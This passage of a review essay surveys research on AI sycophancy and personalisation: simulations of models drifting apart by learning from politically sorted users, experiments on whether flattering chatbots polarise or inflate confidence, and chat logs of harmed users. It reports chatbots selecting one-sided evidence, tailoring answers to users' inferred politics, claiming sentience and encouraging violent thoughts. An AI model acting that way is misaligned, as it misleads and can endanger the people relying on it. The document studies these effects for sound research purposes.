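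### Uniform advice and lost diversity

When everyone follows the same advice, errors also become harder to discover. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates 100 research teams that each make 20 yes-or-no choices about method. The value of one choice depends on others, so a good statistical tool may be useless with the wrong kind of data. Teams can copy a successful neighbour, test a change themselves or ask an AI, which can advise on ten of the choices. The basic AI gives every team the most successful team's current choices on those ten.

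This uniform advice reduced the variety of methods by 25% on average. The loss did no harm when the ten choices were largely independent of the other ten and teams had little expertise of their own and used the AI moderately. Otherwise, the AI often brought no lasting benefit and sometimes did harm. Teams that could test 15 of the 20 choices themselves gained early from the AI but often finished worse off than teams without it. They had settled too soon on the method that looked best at the time, much as Zollman's well-connected scientists did.

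Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. Recommending the choices of a random team from the top tenth helped only when the problem split neatly into two parts. Personalised advice, in which the AI found the single change that would most improve each team's method, helped across a much wider range of problems. At low rates of use, it preserved or slightly increased variety.

This is an argument for a kind of tailoring very different from sycophancy. The AI in the simulation fits its advice to a team's circumstances, and the team sees at once whether the advice works. Nobody in the simulation holds a mistaken belief that the AI could reinforce. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that personalisation could strengthen confirmation bias and polarisation, which their model leaves out. A chatbot is tailoring in their sense if it answers a question about vaccines differently for someone with a severe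 allergy, but not if it answers differently according to how the person votes.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* offers another way to avoid uniformity. It compares one general AI with two specialised ones, each trained on the group that has first-hand information about a topic. The specialised pair always improves learning, while replacing it with the general AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. This assumes somebody knows which group is informed about each topic, and people often disagree about that. But specialising by topic does not require separate audiences, so people on both sides could still share one source on vaccines and another on taxes.

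### Models that learn from their own audiences

Competition between AI companies produces another kind of variety, in which people with different politics use different models. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, simulate what happens if each model then learns from its own users. Their simulation has 5,000 people and four models, each with a position on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half of the people are spread around −0.4 and half around 0.4. The models start close to the centre, with small random differences.

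In each of 100 rounds, people choose a model, with a preference for those near their own position. The strength of that preference is *α*. Every user then gives feedback that reflects their own views, and each model moves as follows:

new position = old position + *η* × (audience's average feedback − old position) − *b* × old position

The model's responsiveness to feedback is *η*, and the strength of its pull towards a shared baseline at zero is *b*. In the main simulations, *α* is 4, *η* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.01. The models drift apart and their audiences separate, even if no company plans it. A model that starts slightly to the left of the others nearly always stays there, and the correlation between starting and final positions is 0.974.

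A rough calculation made for this text shows when the process takes off. Suppose that *α* is 4 and one model sits 0.01 to the right of the average model. It attracts an audience whose average view is about 0.016 to the right of centre. The audience is further out than the model, so learning from it moves the model outwards. While differences are small, they grow when

*α* × (users' average distance from the centre) > 1 + *b*/*η*.

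The average distance in these simulations is about 0.41, which gives the following thresholds.

| Responsiveness (*η*) | Pull to the baseline (*b*) | Preference (*α*) needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.9 |
| 0.018 | 0.01 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.9 |

Törnberg and colleagues estimate *α* for real people from an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one to work with. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one, even though participants in the later task earned money for accurate answers. These gaps correspond to an *α* between 1 and 4, depending on how much people thought the models differed. Three of the four published estimates are about 2 or lower,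 below every threshold in the table. The main simulations use a value close to the highest estimate.

Habit could make divergence more likely. Participants returned to a model they had previously preferred in 71% of cases, and adding this tendency to the simulation increased the divergence. Brand loyalty seems to explain part of this habit. Calculated from the published parameters, the rate was about 77% when participants saw the models' names and 65% when they did not.

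People are already sorting themselves between chatbots along political lines outside the laboratory. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses 1,671,841 requests on X for the chatbots Grok or Perplexity to check a claim. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

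Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback can move models apart by training two copies of the same model on invented users whose preferences came from opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and the other's was 90% Republicans. On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers 40.9% of the time for a small Qwen model, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences may be chance effects of training, since the researchers did not train two copies on the same audience for comparison. But in all 15 runs the average difference went in the expected political direction.

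The 90/10 split is far more extreme than the sorting in the human experiment, and gentler training produced differences of only 3% to 4% for Qwen and Mistral. The spiral depends on people noticing differences like these and choosing models because of them, which nobody has yet tested. The simulated people also never change their minds, so the simulation shows how models and their audiences could separate. Any effect on the users' own beliefs would be additional.

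### Keeping competing models together

Törnberg and colleagues tested three changes to the simulation. In the first, people chose models as before, but the researchers shuffled the feedback among users before it reached the models. The differences between models almost disappeared. Sorting users among models therefore made the models diverge only when each model also learned from its own users.

Shuffling tested the mechanism, but companies could adopt the second change, pooling. Each model learns from the average feedback of all users, including those who chose a competitor, and this also suppressed the divergence. In a training experiment with a very small Qwen model, two copies gave different answers to 31.9% of questions when they learned from separate audiences. The figure fell to 21.3% when a quarter of the feedback came from the whole population, 10.0% when three-quarters did and 3.8%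 when all of it did. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures could easily change, but the decline was steady.

The third change strengthened the pull towards the shared baseline from 0.01 to 0.05, which dampened the divergence. This fits the last row of the table, where even the strongest estimated preference is too weak to start the spiral. A company can apply such a pull without its competitors' data, whereas pooling across companies requires rivals to share valuable data. Both measures make a model less responsive to its users, and those who prefer a model that agrees with them may leave for a company that uses neither.

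### One model with different answers

People who use the same model may still get different answers. In another experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on feedback from both parties, labelled by party. Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, while the small Qwen model did so for 3–4%. This reversed the earlier ranking, in which separately trained copies of Mistral had differed the least and those of Qwen the most. With one run per model, the reversal may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a company could keep its models from diverging and still divide its users by giving them different answers, which would be harder for outsiders to see.

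Existing models already adapt their answers to the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) finds that standard tests of political bias partly measure how a model adapts to the person it thinks is asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) finds that a user's stated ideology influenced answers more than any other personal detail in every model analysed, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

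Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that knows more than its user and cares about both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. As in the Bayesian models of flattery, users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, which leads to polarisation, while those who see through it still learn less. Better-informed users get more informative, less tilted advice, so this kind of tailoring is worst for the people who most need the information.

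In the lock-in model, if every user had a private AI that learned only from them, *N* − 1 would equal 1, so lock-in would require very strong trust between the user and the AI. If lock-in still happened, the early errors of 100 people would no longer cancel out. Each person would become fixed on their own mistake, which would usually be larger than the crowd's and different from their neighbour's. With a shared model, everyone risks the same error, which may be small but which few people would be in a position to notice.

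How much tailoring is desirable therefore depends on what it changes. A model can give people different examples, explanations and practical advice while giving everyone the same account of the evidence. Questions of value are harder because a good answer may depend on who is asking. If someone asks which party's tax plan suits their priorities, giving everyone the same recommendation would impose somebody else's priorities on them. A company that wants to keep facts common and advice personal has to decide which questions are factual and which call for personal advice, and people disagree about that too.

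### Who should set the baseline

In the simulation, the shared baseline is zero, halfway between two equally large camps. Real companies have no such obvious point. Pooled feedback would put the baseline at the average user's position, which would give the larger group more say and would not distinguish popular answers from correct ones. Törnberg and colleagues accept that pooling doesn't settle whose preferences should count, how to combine them, or when to protect a minority's claims from the majority.

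Weighting the groups differently in the AI's training data can also distort the population's beliefs. Suppose that two-thirds of a population belong to a majority group and that people are five times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups. The majority's initial information should get 67% of the weight in the population's final belief. A calculation from the formula in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, assuming moderate reliance on the AI, gives it 76% when people learn only from each other and 82% when they also learn from an AI trained mostly (90%) on the majority. Training the AI on the two groups in proportion to their size lowers this to 72%. Favouring the minority can help further, but only at intermediate levels of segregation. If the groups mix freely, it overcorrects, and if they hardly mix, the AI amplifies the minority's errors.

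Companies currently set the baseline themselves, and a single sentence in a model's instructions can shift it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* examines the "Explain this post" button on X, which uses Grok with instructions that X has published. The researchers ran the instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's explanations backed the writer's position an estimated 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion rights. Most of that gap came from one guideline, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. The researchers doubt that European law would prevent such a bias, since it is unclear whether the AI Act requires companies even to test for it or disclose it.

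The audit was possible only because X had published the instructions, which is a good reason to require other companies to publish theirs. Törnberg and colleagues go further and propose independent audits, shared reference data and public participation in setting the baseline, with governments helping rival companies to coordinate. Public participation makes most sense for questions of value. A baseline that represented everyone's opinion fairly could still be wrong about whether a vaccine is safe, so the people setting it would need to put evidence ahead of public opinion on such factual questions. A government that helps to set the baseline also gains influence over what millions of people hear, so people who had no part in setting it should be able to check it too.

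## The points in dispute and what experiments with people show

The value of each remedy depends on facts about people that are only assumed in the models. If ordinary chatbots do not drive people apart, making the chatbots less agreeable will do little to reduce polarisation. If most of the harm falls on a few users, protecting them may do more good than changing the chatbot for everyone. And if people leave a chatbot that agrees with them less, a company that adopts the remedy will lose them to a competitor. Researchers have studied each of these points in experiments or real chat logs, and some of their results seem to contradict each other.

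### Advice that brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran the broadest experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30 used in an earlier study. The decisions included splitting money between savings and a stock fund, choosing how much of $3 to give a stranger, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Each decision had four steps.

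1. The participant read about the problem and said which way they were leaning, for instance towards giving a lot or a little.
2. A random draw gave them no chatbot, a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or the same chatbot with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.
3. Those with a chatbot talked to it for between two and a half and four minutes.
4. The participant made a final decision.

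The researchers then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Yet of 249 experts asked what a sycophantic chatbot would do in these tasks, 82% had predicted a wider gap.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction increased this share to 77% and reduced the narrowing of the gap to 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. Sycophancy pushed people's views apart, but not enough to outweigh the conversation's other effects.

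Much of the rest of what participants got was probably information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made them more confident, even in tasks that depended on their own preferences, where nobody can check whether the extra confidence was justified. Polarisation can therefore fall while certainty rises.

A rough calculation for this report, based on a straight line through the results for the two chatbots, suggests that advice starts to push people apart once about 80% of the considerations support the user. This is only a guess, because 80% is just beyond the range that Conlon and Schwardmann tested. They also sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models. Nearly three-quarters of these models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the modified one.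 Sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024.

These results fit poorly with the Bayesian models' naive user, who treats every report as impartial. In the simulations of Chandra and colleagues, such a user no longer recovers from an error when half of the reports support it. In these results, well over half of the considerations supported the participant's side, yet participants still moved towards the other side. Supporting and opposing considerations were about equally strongly associated with people's choices, so the shift does not seem to be due to opposing considerations carrying more weight.

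Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side, and that they correct for this. Suppose the chatbot's honest estimate of some quantity is 40, and two users initially estimate it at 70 and 10. Each user then moves halfway towards what they think the chatbot's honest estimate is. If the chatbot shifts its answer by 10 towards each user and both correct for this, they both infer 40, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 to 30. If it shifts its answer by 25 and they still correct for only 10, the gap shrinks to 45. If it shifts its answer by 10 and they don't correct at all, the gap shrinks to 40.

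This explanation has some support. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, perhaps because they had learned how much chatbots flatter. Such learning could also help explain why warnings about flattery had so little effect in the experiment on warning labels, since people may already have been allowing for the flattery. However, the weekly users also found the chatbot more useful, so they may instead have converged more because they paid more attention to it.

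### Attitudes that became more extreme

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total and found what most of the experts expected. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Three groups talked about gun control, the first with an ordinary chatbot, the second with a chatbot that validated their views, and the third with a chatbot that questioned their views. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

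In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and increased certainty by 4.04, while the questioning chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28. These are small effects for one conversation. If two opposing camps each moved outwards by 2.68 points on a 100-point scale, the gap between them would grow by about 5 points. By comparison, chatbots that argued openly against conspiracy theories lowered belief in them by 11 to 15 points.

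The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The two research teams therefore disagree less about ordinary chatbots than their papers' titles suggest, since neither found that these chatbots moved people's views further apart. They differ over whether an ordinary chatbot brings people's views closer together, and over what happens when researchers make it more sycophantic.

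The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested which part of sycophancy matters. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or challenged the participant's view, and others only validated or disagreed with it. Supporting facts made attitudes more extreme than challenging facts did. Without facts, the validating and disagreeing chatbots did not differ in this way. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's agreement did, and that flattery predicted them least. Both results support the Bayesian models' shared assumption that a sycophantic chatbot changes beliefs mainly through the evidence it selects.

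### Why the results differ

Findings can appear to conflict because studies use different comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the more sycophantic of their two chatbots left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the other did. Had they tested only the chatbots, they might have concluded that sycophantic AI polarises. But they also included a group without a chatbot, and compared with that group, neither chatbot increased polarisation by this measure.

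Some of the best-known evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people on personal conflicts. In one of them, which the 2025 preprint describes in detail, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right, on a 7-point scale, than those whose chatbot did not automatically take their side, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment had no group that didn't talk to a chatbot, so part of the difference may have come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people less sure of themselves.

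A quarrel can polarise two people if both ask a language model for advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, describing each one once from each person's side. With no special instructions, the model cleared both people of blame in 25% of cases. The figure rose to 63% when they told it to put agreement first.

Rathje and colleagues had a control group, so the lack of one cannot explain their findings. The difference in topics is a more likely explanation. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had probably never considered the problem before and had formed their leaning a minute earlier, so even a biased adviser could tell them something new. People who have argued about abortion for years have already heard most of the arguments. In the two-person example, the evidence *e* would be strong in the first case and weak in the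 second, where it would offset less of the chatbot's reinforcement *s*.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks or between objective and subjective ones, so the distinction cannot simply be between facts and values. But none of their tasks concerned an issue that defines a political party, and they accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved.

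Naveed and Fain chose topics that are contested but less tied to identity, such as a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They assigned 200 people to an ordinary chatbot, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, or an "objective" one that put accuracy first. Opinions grew stronger in 26% to 28% of discussions with the first three and in 19% with the objective one. The chatbots did not differ significantly in how often opinions changed at all. With about 50 people per chatbot, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and it had no comparison group without a chatbot.

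Chatbots described as "sycophantic" also differ widely. Even with Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot, 23% of the considerations it gave supported the other side. A chatbot with stronger instructions to affirm the user may give fewer of these, and by the rough calculation above, a small increase in one-sidedness could be enough to change the result from no effect to polarisation.

Both teams tested brief conversations, so length of use does not explain their disagreement, but the brevity limits what either can show. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants received four or five replies per decision, whereas a naive user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations needs at least 12 misleading reports to go from even odds to 99% confidence in a falsehood.

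The longest experiment on sycophancy so far found little sign of growing certainty. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report five studies with 3,075 people. In one, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one in 12 sessions over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also did not rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person, whereas people in the experiments of Rathje and colleagues did so after a single conversation.

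This is only weak evidence against spirals, which in the formal models come from repeated questions about the same claim. Participants instead picked topics from a list of 16, and the chatbot forgot each conversation when it ended.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to combine these designs. The same people would consider both unfamiliar decisions and long-held political beliefs, either without a chatbot or with one that is impartial, ordinary or strongly sycophantic. They would return to the same beliefs over several months, and the researchers would measure accuracy as well as the gap between camps. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a project that covers part of this by varying how sycophantic a chatbot is and measuring both how far opinions shift and how good people's decisions are.

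### A first experiment with a network

In all of these experiments, participants talked to a chatbot but not to each other. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) put people and AI into the same network, a five-by-five grid. Each position on the grid started with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease.

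In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the statements from the neighbouring positions and the previous one from their own. The participant then chose the statement this group would be most likely to agree with and rewrote it. The researchers filled the grid with people, with copies of the model Grok-4-Fast, or with equal numbers of both. They coded each statement as 1 (for the claim), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against) and measured polarisation as the variance of these codes, which started close to 1.

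By the end, polarisation had fallen to 0.45 in the human-only network, to an average of 0.36 in the AI-only network and to 0.20 in the mixed network. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that AI may help to bridge opposing views, but they call the results preliminary. They ran the human-only and mixed networks only once each. They ran the AI-only network 21 times, and their statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. If networks with people vary as much, the difference of 0.25 between the human-only and mixed networks could easily be due to chance.

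The instructions may have mattered as much as the mix of participants. Final polarisation was 0.57 when the researchers asked the AI agents for their own opinion and 0.36 when they asked for the group's likely view. In the mixed network, statements against the claim disappeared, and the polarisation measure would have fallen just as far if statements supporting the claim had disappeared instead.

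The experiment provides little evidence about sycophancy, because its AI spoke as one of the neighbours and did not advise anybody privately. It also tracked statements as they passed from one participant to the next, so it could not show whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers could adapt the method to test directly whether the effect of contact with others outweighs that of flattery. They would need to keep the same people in the network throughout, have them state their own beliefs and let them consult private chatbots between rounds. They would also need dozens of networks to separate an effect from chance.

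### Whether averages hide a harmed minority

Even if people with opposing leanings end up closer together on average, some may become far more extreme. Batista and Griffiths prove that sycophantic conversations leave the average belief unchanged. So if one group starts out 70% sure of a claim and another 30%, the gap between their averages stays at 40 points even when nearly everyone in both groups has become extreme.

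Conlon and Schwardmann measured a gap of this kind. Their near-zero result for the more sycophantic chatbot is what the theorem would predict, so it cannot rule out that some participants moved a long way outwards. With the chatbot of Chandra and colleagues, which always supports the view the user has just voiced, the gap should widen. In a calculation made for this text, one report moves the averages from 70% and 30% to about 73% and 27%. Comparing how widely choices varied within each group, with and without a chatbot, would be a simple way to check the existing data for extreme shifts that don't show in the averages.

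The most severe harm may be too rare for any of these experiments to detect. If a chatbot moved one especially susceptible person in a thousand by three standard deviations, the average would shift by 0.003 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the standard error in Conlon and Schwardmann's main result. The three-week trial had about 340 people in each group. If one user in a thousand developed a delusion in that time, there would be about a 70% chance that a group of that size included no such person.

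Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported harm. They recruited the participants through a support group, journalists, word of mouth and a volunteer survey on whether chatbots can cause unintended harm. They excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions and eight logs that were not in English.

A sample like this can show that something happens and what it looks like. In these logs, chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. A company could use such findings to decide which replies to test for. Even without knowing how common spirals are, it could conclude that a chatbot should never encourage violence.

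The sample cannot show how common the harm is, because the 19 logs would look the same whether one user in a thousand or one in a million had a similar experience. It also cannot show that sycophancy caused the delusions. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, but ordinary GPT-5.4-mini validated the user in 78% of its replies when Naveed and Fain gave it more than 8,000 social prompts, mostly requests for advice and accounts of conflicts. The two figures come from different models and definitions, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many people who never become deluded receive replies that are about as sycophantic.

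Comparisons within the logs are more informative but still ambiguous. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 paper on how such delusions might develop, describes links of this kind as correlations. The chatbot's affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and draw more affection from it.

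Researchers have also looked for groups of people who are especially easy to influence, but so far without much success. In the three-week trial, the main effects were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. Cheng and colleagues found that controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed their results, and concluded that anyone can be susceptible.

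This fits the simulations of Chandra and colleagues, in which all users are identical and chance determines who spirals. But the traits that predict a small change in an average person may not predict a delusion. A psychiatrist would probably ask first about a history of psychosis, severe lack of sleep or drug use. If such risk factors matter most, detecting spirals as they develop would be a better remedy than making the chatbot slightly less agreeable for everyone. Lowering the overall rate of sycophancy would make more sense if chance matters most, because there would be no group to single out in advance.

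Two studies could help decide between these possibilities. One would compare the logs of harmed users with those of similar people who talked to the same models for as long without harm, to see whether the chatbots or the users behaved differently. The other would randomly assign ordinary users to a more or a less sycophantic chatbot and count serious harms. It would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one case in a thousand to two. Only a company with many users could easily run an experiment that large. The company would also have to decide whether it is ethical to expose people to the more sycophantic version, though they might already be using it.

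### Whether people would accept less agreement

Cheng and colleagues warn that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy because people like it. In the preprint's two experiments, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones, and saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

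Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. This last difference is only marginally significant, but participants had a reason to answer truthfully because they knew their answer could decide which chatbot they got later. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised demand by more than 5 points, so the quality of the model affected demand more than the added sycophancy did.

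These findings are compatible because the experiments compare different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and compared it with a less agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot of ordinary sycophancy with a more agreeable one. Naveed and Fain made both comparisons in one experiment.

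| Experiment | Less agreeable chatbot | More agreeable chatbot | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Does not automatically take the user's side | About as agreeable as commercial models | The more agreeable one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Affirms the user's views | The more agreeable one (chosen by 54.6%) |
| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Ordinary | The ordinary one, by 0.64 points out of 5 for satisfaction |
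| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | Boosts the user's confidence | The ordinary one, by 0.03 points out of 5 for enjoyment |

Together, the results suggest that users' approval rises with agreement up to about the level of today's chatbots and then levels off. This partly supports the formal work on training, in which human approval rewards agreement. It counts against the fear that competition will make chatbots ever more sycophantic. But a company that made its chatbot less sycophantic would probably see approval fall.

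The size of the loss would depend on whether people miss the agreement or the kindness. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective chatbot 0.78 points lower for respect than the ordinary one, even though it was instructed to remain respectful. The researchers did not vary tone separately, so they cannot tell whether people disliked the chatbot's conclusions or its manner. According to The Decoder, a neutral, machine-like tone did not weaken the influence of sycophantic replies in the study by Cheng and colleagues, so making a chatbot colder would not by itself protect users.

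Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to separating the two by giving all their chatbots the same instructions on tone. They asked 500 people to try all three kinds, without labels, and choose one to continue with. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. However, the researchers had also removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, so it may still have seemed less warm.

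The most hopeful evidence for a compromise comes from the third experiment of Rathje and colleagues, in which one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A chatbot that acknowledged people's feelings but gave them balanced evidence might therefore keep most of its appeal while polarising them less. This may not work for personal conflicts, where telling someone that their anger makes sense can be hard to distinguish from telling them that they are right.

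A small majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, and the rest preferred a neutral or challenging one. A company could let each user choose, but Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since most people choose sycophancy even after trying the alternatives. Letting users choose might also leave the people who most need correction with the most sycophantic chatbot, though nobody has tested whether people with extreme beliefs are more likely to choose it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people were keener to consult AI on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones, so people may accept disagreement more readily about a tax bill than about a quarrel with a friend.

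Liking a chatbot that agrees may also affect people's other relationships. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, participants felt more strongly that they had talked their situation through enough, and expected that making a friend or relative understand it would take more effort. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

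The network models fix the strength of contact between people in advance, so they leave out the possibility that sycophancy leads people to take fewer of their doubts to friends. If it does, more sycophancy (a higher *s*) would also mean less contact (a lower *c*), and the gap in the two-person example would grow for both reasons. The evidence for this is thin so far, because participants in the trial spent no less time with other people. They may have talked with them about different things, but the trial did not report this.

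The downside of a less agreeable chatbot also depends on whether dissatisfied users leave. People in Naveed and Fain's experiment sent the objective chatbot about as many messages as the others, but they were paid to take part. In their separate experiment with 198 people writing emails, users of the objective chatbot expanded their drafts the most, by about 15 words compared with 9 for the ordinary one, but the final emails were no better or worse. Users who see no benefit in the result have little reason to keep using a less pleasant chatbot.

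Some observers expect accurate answers to prevail eventually over flattering ones because they are more useful. According to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026), the *Financial Times*' data editor argues that AI tends to move people towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are consistent with that, but their participants could not switch to a competitor's chatbot during a task.

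A trial with paying customers would give a clearer answer. A company could randomly assign some customers a chatbot that selects evidence impartially but is as warm as before, and others a chatbot that is both impartial and less warm. After six months, it could compare cancellations, usage and the accuracy of customers' beliefs across the groups. If only the less warm version lost customers, companies could reduce sycophancy without losing many customers. If both versions did, a company acting alone would be at a disadvantage, which would strengthen the case for industry-wide rules.
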